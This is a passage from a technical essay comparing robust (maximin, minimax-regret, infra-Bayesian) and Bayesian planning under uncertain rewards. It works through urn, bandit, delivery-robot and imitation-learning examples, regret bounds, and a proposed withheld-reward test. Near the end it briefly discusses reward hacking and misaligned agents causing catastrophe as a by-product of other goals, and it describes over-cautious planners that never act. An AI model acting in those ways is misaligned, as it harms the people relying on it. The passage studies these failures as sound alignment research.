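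The function $L$ is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others, so $\mu L$ is the part of the distribution that is still possible. The function $g$ gives the agent's return for each outcome, and $\mu((1-L)g)$ is the expected return from the outcomes the observation rules out. This update adds that amount to the offset, whereas Bayes' rule would discard it.

A final step rescales the set so that a return of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a return of 1 everywhere has value 1. The rescaling subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

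In the urn, the observation is "not yellow". With $k$ black balls, the remaining weight is 30/90 on red and $k/90$ on black. Yellow would have paid 1 with probability $(60-k)/90$, so that is the offset. The values are linear in $k$, which means that the agent only has to check the two extreme urns:

| Black balls in the urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
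|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Betting on black is worth 2/3 in both cases, while betting on red could be worth only 1/3. The agent bets on black, as planned, and these are the same numbers it had before the draw. (The rescaling step changes nothing here, because the values of 0 and 1 are already right.)

Diffractor and Vanessa's own example fits shared dynamics even better. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". Under one reward function, Copy, the agent gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. Under the other, Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

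If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps under Copy and does no harm under Reverse Heads. If the coin lands heads, the agent learns nothing about which reward function is correct, because heads had a probability of 1/2 under both. If it then applies maximin to the remaining choice, "heads" and "tails" both have a worst case of 0, so it has no reason to prefer either.

Before the toss, the agent had a reason to choose always saying "tails", which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. The offsets preserve this difference. Had the coin landed tails, the agent would have earned 1 under Copy and 0.5 under Reverse Heads, so the offsets are half those amounts, 0.5 and 0.25.

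| Reward function | Offset | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lowest value | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the candidates share their dynamics and the agent gets no reward signal, the scale shrinks by the same factor for every candidate, and only the offsets can differ. As in the two-step job, the planner has to track how much reward it has already collected under each candidate. Here it also has to track how much it would have collected if random events had turned out differently.

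The update was not entirely new. Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule for economics in 1993. Infra-Bayesianism combines it with reinforcement learning.

One can reasonably object to letting payoffs that are no longer possible affect a decision. If yellow had paid nothing, the offsets would all be zero, the worst cases would be 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and the agent would bet on red both before and after the news. So two agents who face the same bet with the same evidence can choose differently only because a yellow ball would have paid one of them. An agent that cares about the guarantee it had at the start should accept this, since it would otherwise lose that guarantee, but an agent that cares only about the rest of the game has no obvious reason to. A Bayesian doesn't have to choose between these attitudes, because they lead to the same bet.

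### Infra-Bayesian agents on small bandit problems

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It works on stateless problems, where the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Most of these are bandits, in which each action ("arm") gives a reward with some probability.

The agent can represent two kinds of uncertainty. It averages over some hypotheses using a Bayesian prior, and keeps others in an unweighted set that it judges by the worst case. It can also nest one kind inside the other. The update is linear, so it creates no new extreme points, and the agent only has to store and update the extreme hypotheses.

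As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single hypothesis containing an ordinary prior. On four two-armed bandits, its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

They then tried an adversarial bandit. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step for reasons the agent doesn't know, so it can't reliably predict the next reward from past ones. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and never switches, even if arm 1 keeps giving more.

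This agent's worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents. Arm 2's reward per pull is at most 0.3 below arm 1's, while arm 1's can be 0.5 below arm 2's. The comparison is weak because each Bayesian agent had a prior that put all its probability on one corner of the allowed range, and it was already clear that a Bayesian agent can do badly with an extreme prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

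The trap bandit is more informative, and its hypotheses differ only in their rewards. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe, or it may be risky, in which case the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but assigns no probabilities to "safe" and "risky".

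The Bayesian agents also have a prior for "risky", which is either accurate or badly wrong. Greedy agents always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Agents that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
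|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

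In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, without needing that prior. A greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior had more than 60 times as much median regret. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about 100 times as much median regret as the greedy Bayesian.

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. At that rate, the trapped arm returns 9.6 less per pull on average than the safer arm. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, learned which arm gave more reward, and then avoided the trapped one. The wrong-prior Bayesian seems to have kept pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe. About 63 percent of runs would then have a catastrophe within 100 pulls, close to the observed 65 percent.

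In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent finds the better arm almost immediately but then avoids it for the rest of the run, so it can't discover that the arm is safe.

Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are. If we take the medians as typical losses, then in a safe world a cautious planner loses about 39 more than the Bayesian whose prior is 1 percent, and in a risky world it loses about 600 less. Caution is therefore better on average if more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. A Bayesian can also be cautious without an accurate prior. If it has identified the arm with the higher reward and plans only one pull ahead, it will avoid that arm whenever its probability for "risky" is above 4 percent. The wrong prior did so much damage because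 it was below that threshold when the true probability was 99 percent.

The experiments also don't show how much the new update's offsets contributed, because none of the competing methods updates each hypothesis by Bayes' rule and then applies maximin. The trap bandit experiment mainly compares worst-case choice with average-case choice.

Aryal and colleagues also test their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains 1 dollar. The agent takes only the closed box if the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent, and both boxes if it is lower, which is optimal when the predictor reads the agent's policy. The agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn, and the experiment does not test planning under uncertain rewards.

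Aryal and colleagues say their program is limited to finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and that work on multi-step decisions is under way. The agents also see the rewards they earn, so even the trap bandit doesn't test an agent whose intended reward stays hidden. Regret against the best policy still grows in proportion to the number of steps, so doubling the pulls in a safe trap bandit would roughly double the regret.

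### What the regret bounds promise

Appel and Kosoy's later paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proves that regret can grow more slowly than this, but it measures regret differently. A model specifies a set of possible outcome distributions for each action, and the environment can pick any of them at each step, even in response to what the agent has done. Let $V_M$ be the best average reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew model $M$. If $M$ is true, regret over $T$ rounds is

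$$T\,V_M - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

in the worst environment that $M$ allows.

In the adversarial bandit, $V_M$ is 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 2 gets at least that much, so it has no regret by this measure, even if arm 1 would have given 0.3 more reward every time. The lower standard is used because in some robust MDPs, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so no algorithm could give a useful guarantee.

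The main result for sequential tasks concerns episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent doesn't know the sets of possible transitions and rewards at the start. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound and the best earlier one are

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H^2\,(S A\,T^2)^{1/3}$$

where $T$ is now the number of episodes. With the new bound, 100 times as many episodes reduce the average regret per episode by a factor of 10. With the old one, they reduce it by a factor of about 4.6.

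The new bound is better only if $T$ is large. One factor of $H$ in the old bound comes from the larger total rewards that the earlier work allowed. Without that factor, the two bounds cross at $T = S^7 A$. With 10 states and 5 actions, that is 50 million episodes, although the constants could change this figure a lot.

The paper also improves a regret bound for robust linear bandits, in which linear equations describe the distributions that a model allows. The bound still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but it is now proportional to the dimension of the set of models instead of the square of that dimension.

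The algorithm behind these results alternates between forecasting and choosing. For a finite set of models, the forecasts come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the forecasts contradict it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate rewards. The market sets odds that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, which limits how wrong the forecasts can be. With 1,000 models, the total squared error (by a standard measure of distance between distributions) stays below about 12 with 99 percent probability, however many rounds there are.

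The algorithm then picks a random mix of actions that either earns nearly as much reward as the plausible models predict or produces evidence that distinguishes them. It isn't computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether a fast algorithm could achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret on the episodic tasks. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to show which sets of models an agent can learn at all.

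The bounds apply only when the agent can always calculate its reward from what it observes. This includes cases where the reward signal is truthful or a human rating is the intended reward, but not cases where the reward stays hidden.

### Low regret can still allow foolish behaviour

Critics of infra-Bayesianism have argued since 2023 that guarantees of this kind are weak even when their assumptions hold. Regret here measures how far the agent's reward falls short of what it could have secured in the worst case. If the actual environment is more favorable than the worst case, the agent can miss out on the extra reward and still have no regret.

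Suppose a household robot has learned that watering the plants adds 0.1 to each day's reward. The rest of the day's reward, anywhere from 0 to 0.9, depends on the weather and on visitors, which it can't predict. The most it can guarantee is 0.1 a day. If the weather and visitors bring 0.3 a day, a robot that never waters the plants still gets well above the guarantee. Its regret is negative by the formula, although it knowingly gives up 0.1 every day.

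Adding a model to the set can fix this case. If the robot also has a model in which watering adds 0.1 and everything else brings at least 0.3, that model is true too. The guaranteed reward is now 0.4, and a robot that doesn't water the plants has a regret of 0.1 a day. Because the bound holds for every true model in the set, the agent must earn nearly as much as the highest reward that any of them guarantees. The strength of the bound therefore depends on how well the agent's models account for reward that comes from other sources, and no one has shown how detailed the models would have to be for a realistic environment.

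The regret bound doesn't imply that an agent will keep watering the plants. Defenders can reply that no sensible algorithm would stop, because an agent that always follows the best plan for some plausible model will keep watering them unless stopping is better under one of those models. This is probably true of the algorithms people would write.

Standard Bayesian guarantees are more limited, because they usually don't apply if the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian model can be true even if it leaves most of the world undescribed, as the robot's model of the plants does, so its guarantee applies in many more situations.

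Neither theory works well when mistakes can't be undone. The episodic bound assumes that the task starts afresh after every episode, so the agent can try things without lasting harm. A robot that doesn't know whether its owner minds it throwing away old letters would do better to ask than to experiment, because the letters don't come back for the next episode.

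## Judge robust planning against Bayesian planning

If a planner can randomise, the minimax theorem implies that its robust policy is also an optimal Bayesian policy for some prior. This doesn't settle which approach works better, because that prior has little to do with what anyone believes about the reward. To find out, one has to test policies under a reward that neither planner was given.

### The minimax theorem

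Write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r_i)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ under candidate $r_i$. For a finite list of candidates with shared dynamics,

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_i\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r_i) \;=\; \max_{p}\,\min_{\pi}\, \sum_i p_i\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r_i)$$

On the left, the planner commits to a policy, which is then scored by the candidate reward function that is worst for it. On the right, an opponent announces a prior $p$ and the planner responds with the best policy for it. The opponent's best choice of $p$ is called the least favourable prior.

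The right side can't exceed the left, because a policy's average regret is never more than its largest regret. Average regret is also linear in both the occupancy measure and the prior, and each ranges over a polytope. By the minimax theorem, it then makes no difference which is chosen first, so the two sides are equal. Grand-Clément's result about the best guaranteed return is the same theorem with return in place of regret.

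It follows that, under the least favourable prior, the minimax regret policy has the lowest possible average regret and therefore the highest possible expected return.

The delivery robot's smallest possible largest regret is 142/33, or about 4.30. It achieves this by crossing with probability 2/15, taking the detour with probability 8/11 and waiting with probability 23/165. The least favourable prior is 13/33 for A, 2/33 for B and 18/33 for C. Both sides of the theorem can be checked by hand:

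| Candidate | Regret of the mixed policy |
|---|---|
| A | 8/11 × 4 + 23/165 × 10 = 142/33 |
| B | 2/15 × 26 + 23/165 × 6 = 142/33 |
| C | 2/15 × 5 + 8/11 × 5 = 142/33 |

| Policy | Average regret under the least favourable prior |
|---|---|
| Cross | 2/33 × 26 + 18/33 × 5 = 142/33 |
| Detour | 13/33 × 4 + 18/33 × 5 = 142/33 |
| Wait | 13/33 × 10 + 2/33 × 6 = 142/33 |

The second table shows that every policy has an average regret of at least 4.30 under this prior, so every policy's largest regret must also be at least 4.30. The first table shows that the mixed policy's largest regret is exactly 4.30. If the robot can't randomise, its largest regret is at least 5, so the two sides of the equation are no longer equal.

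Solving the minimax regret program also gives the planner the least favourable prior. Along with the solution, standard software returns a number for each constraint that measures how much that constraint limits the result. The numbers for the candidates' constraints are the probabilities that this prior assigns to the candidates. If a candidate's number is zero, removing that candidate from the list does not change the minimax regret.

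### Why the least favourable prior is not a belief

A Bayesian who believed the least favourable prior would have no reason to randomise. Under that prior, crossing, taking the detour and waiting all have an expected return of 0, so always crossing would be as good as any other plan. But always crossing has a maximum regret of 26.

Maximin makes the robot wait, and the same prior is least favourable for it too. Waiting, crossing, the detour and every mixture of them are therefore all optimal under a single prior, and only the robust rule chooses among them. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes this distinction for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The maximin policy does at least as well under any other prior as under its worst one, whereas a best response to the worst prior may do worse under other priors.

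The least favourable prior also changes with the task, even when nothing has happened that bears on what the owner wants:

| Situation | A | B | C | Smallest possible largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three policies available | 39% | 6% | 55% | 4.30 |
| The robot is not allowed to wait | 87% | 13% | 0% | 3.47 |
| Someone locks a door on the detour | 67% | 33% | 0% | 6.67 |

When the robot can't wait, crossing and the detour are equally bad under C, so C can't cause regret and no longer affects the choice. But a locked door isn't evidence about whether someone is asleep nearby, so it shouldn't change a belief about the owner's wishes.

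Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, found the same kind of dependence in a navigation task with shared dynamics. A point must travel between opposite corners of a map with nine zones in between, and each candidate reward function adds a bonus or penalty of 10 in one zone. The least favourable prior put most of its weight on penalties in the centre and corner zones, which Eysenbach and colleagues compare to a barricade. Those zones got high probabilities because of their position on the map, although there was no reason to think they were more dangerous than the others.

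Finding this prior takes some care. In a simpler example from the same paper, an agent picks a number from 0 to 20 and loses the squared distance to a goal, which is either 0 or a number from 11 to 20. If the agent repeatedly responds to the goal that is currently worst for it, it jumps between 0 and 20 forever. Eysenbach and colleagues use fictitious play instead, in which each side responds to the average of everything the other side has done so far. This converges to even odds on the goals 0 and 20, for which the best choice is 10. (The paper gives 11 as the maximin choice and 16 as the best choice under a uniform prior. Its stated goals actually lead to 10 and 14.)

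The method ends by training a Bayes-optimal policy for the least favourable prior. That works here because 10 is the only best response, but it can fail when several policies are best responses. For the cleaning robot that has time for only one room, the least favourable prior is even odds. Under that prior, always cleaning the attic has the same expected return as choosing the room by coin toss, but only the coin toss guarantees an expected return above 0 whichever reward function is correct.

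In the navigation task with a point agent, fictitious play quickly found a policy with a good worst-case return, while the method that responds only to the current worst case never settled on a policy. Neither method solved a harder version with a car.

### When the equivalence survives learning

The delivery robot learns nothing about its reward while it acts. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove that the theorem still holds for an agent that does learn as it acts, if there are finitely many possible environments, states and actions, and the task has a fixed number of steps.

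A learning policy is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history. A finite task has finitely many deterministic learning policies, though usually a vast number, and any randomised policy is a mixture of them. Average regret is again linear in the mixture and in the prior, so the ordinary minimax theorem applies. Buening and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function but not the transitions. The argument carries over to unknown rewards as long as the reward signals can take only finitely many values, because the number of histories is then still finite.

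The equivalence depends on what regret is measured against. So far, regret has been measured against a planner that is given the correct candidate, but it could instead be measured against one that is given only the prior. Under the designer's prior of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the delivery robot's mixed policy has an average regret of 4.30 by the first measure. Even the best plan for that prior, crossing, has an average regret of 2.18, so that much is unavoidable. The other 2.12 comes from not using the prior.

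The theorem fails when only that second part is measured. An agent that knows the prior before it chooses a policy can always reduce it to zero, but an agent that has to choose first can't, unless one policy is best in every environment. Buening and colleagues prove that when no such policy exists, there is no equilibrium between the agent and its opponent.

They leave open whether the theorem extends to continuous families of priors. They also conjecture that the theorem generally fails for deterministic policies, as it does for the delivery robot.

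The first of the three experimental settings is a bandit in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. With two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the least favourable prior was close to uniform but put slightly more weight on very high and very low probabilities. With more arms or a higher discount factor, it concentrated more around the middle. The usual "uninformative" uniform prior is therefore not the least favourable one, and the least favourable prior depends on the number of arms and the discount factor.

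In the second setting, the agent acted for five steps in one of a finite set of randomly generated environments. With two environments, the minimax policy mixed two policies that were both optimal for the worst prior, and its regret was the same in both environments. With 16, the minimax policy's worst-case regret was significantly lower than that of the best policy for a uniform prior.

The last setting had infinitely many possible environments, each with five states and two actions, and ran for 1,000 steps. No guarantee covers it. Buening and colleagues trained an approximate minimax policy and compared it with the best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst prior they had found. The minimax policy was the most robust overall across six test priors. This is encouraging, but the result depends on which six priors they picked, and the uncertainty throughout was about transitions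 rather than rewards.

### Weighting expected return against CVaR

A designer who trusts a prior to some extent may want a plan somewhere between the two approaches. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL, which maximises a weighted sum of expected return and CVaR:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\left[\lambda \sum_i p_i\, R(\pi, r_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\pi)\right]$$

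Here $\alpha$ is again the fraction of worst cases, which Brown and colleagues write as $1-\alpha$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian planning, and $\lambda = 0$ gives CVaR alone. For the delivery robot and the worst 10 percent, crossing scores $24.3\lambda - 17$ and the detour scores $1.98\lambda + 3.8$. If the robot must pick a single policy, it takes the detour unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.93.

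BROIL also fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of judging a policy by its lowest expected return over a set of priors. In BROIL's set, each candidate's weight can range from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/\alpha$ times its prior probability, or from half to 5.5 times with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The lower limit means a probable candidate always affects the result, which CVaR alone doesn't guarantee, and the upper limit keeps a one-in-a-billion candidate from determining the choice of policy, as it can under maximin.

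This is still a linear program, and solving it for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues first tried BROIL on a factory machine that passes through four stages of wear. In each stage, the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but might cost a lot, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and measured risk over the worst 1 percent. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Policies with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 had a much better CVaR than the $\lambda = 1$ policy and only slightly lower expected return.

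In the other experiment, the agent saw one demonstration on a small grid with white and red cells of unknown reward. The demonstrator avoided red cells but never visited the top right corner, where the shortest way out goes through red. A planner that used the mean reward took this shortcut. When BROIL measured performance by return, even its most cautious version took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells probably had negative reward too, but the cautious version avoided red entirely when performance was measured by return minus the demonstrator's return. This is the zero-point problem again, since subtracting the demonstrator's return resets the zero of every candidate reward function.

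BROIL had better expected return and CVaR than two earlier methods, one based on maximin and one on maximum entropy. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised against. No other method could have beaten BROIL on its own objective, so the experiment shows the trade-off clearly but doesn't test whether the policies do well under a real person's reward.

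A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to such a test. It adapts BROIL to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. The adapted algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the results under every sampled reward function, and gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy did worst. It then adjusts the policy to do better under that weighting.

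In one task, a robot should collect trash and stay out of a grey border region. It has to work this out from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. In another, a robot arm should reach a target without passing through a region that no demonstration entered. The planners never saw the measures in this table:

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey region | Arm: steps in uncertain region | Arm: steps at target |
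|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the better demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Planning for the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Planning for the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both methods start from the same distribution over rewards. The demonstrations contained no information about the uncertain region, so its weight could be anything from −1 to 1. The mean weight happened to be positive, so the mean-reward planner often entered the region. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and the best of five other methods scored 1.7.

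The arm and Boxing results come from only three training runs each, and the time at the target varied so much that the difference between 94.5 and 102.0 means little. For the trash robot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the value of $\lambda$ that worked best (0.8 and 0.3). A designer who can't see the hidden reward couldn't choose $\lambda$ that way.

Training can also fail when $\lambda$ is close to zero. In a navigation task, the policy trained with $\lambda = 0$ had a lower CVaR and a lower expected return than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$, even though its only objective was to maximise CVaR.

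### A test with a withheld reward

A fair comparison of robust and Bayesian planning needs a hidden reward that influences neither plan. The procedure below combines checks that the experiments so far have mostly made separately.

1. Choose a hidden reward and withhold it from the planners and from anyone who tunes them. It shouldn't affect the candidate set, the prior, or settings such as $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Repeat this with many hidden rewards, including some that are not in the candidate set.
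2. Test in situations where the candidates disagree about what to do. A map without lava can't separate a cautious robot from a careless one. The value of learning the true reward is a convenient guide to how much the disagreement matters.
3. Compare each policy with doing nothing and with the best plan from a prior. The Bayesian planner should have the same evidence as the robust one, and the test should include a carefully chosen prior, a uniform one and a badly wrong one. Beating only the wrong one proves little.
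4. Vary the candidate set. Remove candidates one at a time, add a far-fetched one, duplicate one and rescale one, and see how much the policy and its hidden return change.
5. Report the bad cases as well as the average. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, define risk as the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the reference policy, which is easy to estimate from repeated tests.

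Suppose the delivery robot's tester also includes a hidden reward D that isn't on the list. Under D, the parcel contains urgent medicine, so crossing returns 10, the detour −10 and waiting −30.

| Plan | Hidden reward A | Hidden reward B | Hidden reward C | Hidden reward D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's prior: cross | 10 | −20 | −5 | 10 |
| Minimax regret: mix all three | 5.7 | 1.7 | −4.3 | −10.1 |
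| Maximin: wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

Which plan is best on average depends on how often each hidden reward occurs. If the designer's prior is accurate, crossing averages 7.3 and the mixed policy 5.2. If C stays at 2 percent and D never occurs, the mixed policy overtakes crossing once B occurs in more than about 16 percent of cases. The designer estimated 8 percent for B, so an underestimate by about a factor of two would reverse the result.

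The test needs rewards from outside the set, as D shows. The maximin plan guarantees a return of at least 0 under A, B and C, but gets −30 under D. The Bayesian plan does well under D only by luck, because its prior also left D out. If the designer adds D to the set, a maximin planner that has to pick a single policy switches from waiting to the detour.

### How failures show up

A robust planner that is too cautious does not act, so its hidden return matches that of doing nothing in test after test. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Inaction is sometimes right, because every available action may be too risky. Comparing the robust plan with the prior-based plan helps to distinguish these cases. If the prior-based plan regularly gets a higher return and rarely does harm, the robust planner is giving up too much return for its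 guarantee, as the cautious agent did in the safe version of the trap bandit.

Sometimes a single candidate reward function determines the policy, so removing it changes the policy but removing any other does not, as with C for the maximin delivery robot. If that candidate is far-fetched, Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies in full, but if it represents a real danger, the planner is right to guard against it. Either way, it is the candidate to ask the owner about.

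The most misleading failure is a policy with a good worst-case score and a poor hidden return. On some of the correlated-proxy tasks, Max-Min had a better worst-case score than ORPO but a lower hidden return. The set may leave out the hidden reward, or it may contain many rewards that nobody has, so that the planner gives up real value to protect against them. Varying the set helps to detect both problems, because the worst-case score changes a lot while the hidden return stays the same or moves in the opposite direction.

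A Bayesian plan with a bad prior can have a good average return over most tests and a disastrous return in the few where the prior was wrong, so the average alone may hide these failures.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Regret is a poor measure of how serious a failure is. If the surface is harmless, waiting gives the delivery robot a regret of 10, but the only harm is a late parcel. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that a policy can fall far short of the best possible result and still leave people better off than before.

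They propose two other reference points. One is the baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, which is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. Any return below it counts as harmful. The baseline value differs slightly from the return of an agent that does nothing. For instance, without a delivery robot, someone might carry the parcel by hand, and a robot standing idle in the corridor might get in their way.

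Falling below the baseline isn't enough for a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase does that. Orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, sets the scale. It is the expected return when the state of the world has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the sequence of states is statistically independent of the hidden reward and comes from the distribution with the shortest possible computer program. A performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

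$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

If the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, $\eta$ is the fraction of the difference between them that the agent has destroyed.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid that wraps around at the edges. Rewards are high near one random cell and low near another. Past human activity has brought the world close to the good cell, and people will keep moving it closer if no agent interferes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, because good and bad cells balance out for anyone who ignores the reward. An agent that scores 3.9 has therefore destroyed half the value that people already had or would have gained.

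Marklund and colleagues reject using the worst possible return as the bottom of the scale because only a capable and malicious agent would produce it. The usual worry about misaligned AI is that an agent pursues some other goal and causes a catastrophe as a by-product. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest. The animals lose their habitat, but they would be much worse off if people set out to torture them.

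The main example is a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. Replacing every block in the world with random blocks or air would destroy the city, which almost anyone would call a catastrophe. But a designer with a phobia of spiders could imagine something worse, a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. A very short program can describe random blocks or empty air, but probably not a beautiful city or a hideous one. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline and far above the worst case. If the scale ended at the spider city, losing everything might be scored as a moderate loss.

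The worst-case value that Marklund and colleagues reject is the lowest return that any policy could get under the true reward. Maximin planning instead uses the lowest return that a given policy gets under any of the candidate rewards, so their objection doesn't apply to it. A planner can choose a policy by maximin, and a tester can still judge the outcome by baseline and orthogonal value.

They also have reservations about other reference points. An agent that acts at random would barely affect a Minecraft city but could wreck a more fragile environment, so its return doesn't mean the same thing in every environment. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, but that policy may be very good, and doing worse than it then needn't be harmful. A single reference point also can't distinguish a slight loss from a huge one.

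The definition is limited in practice because no general method can find the shortest program for a distribution, although Marklund and colleagues say that any very simple distribution is enough for interpreting the result. Both values also require a distribution over the hidden reward, which a robust planner doesn't have.

A more serious problem is that the definition measures performance by expected return, averaged over the designer's uncertainty. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that raises the return to 110 with probability 99 percent and otherwise destroys everything, for a return of 0, has an expected return of 108.9. The definition doesn't count this performance as catastrophic to any degree. To account for the 1 percent, an evaluator could apply the same scale to each hidden reward separately and report how often, and how far, the agent falls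 below the baseline.
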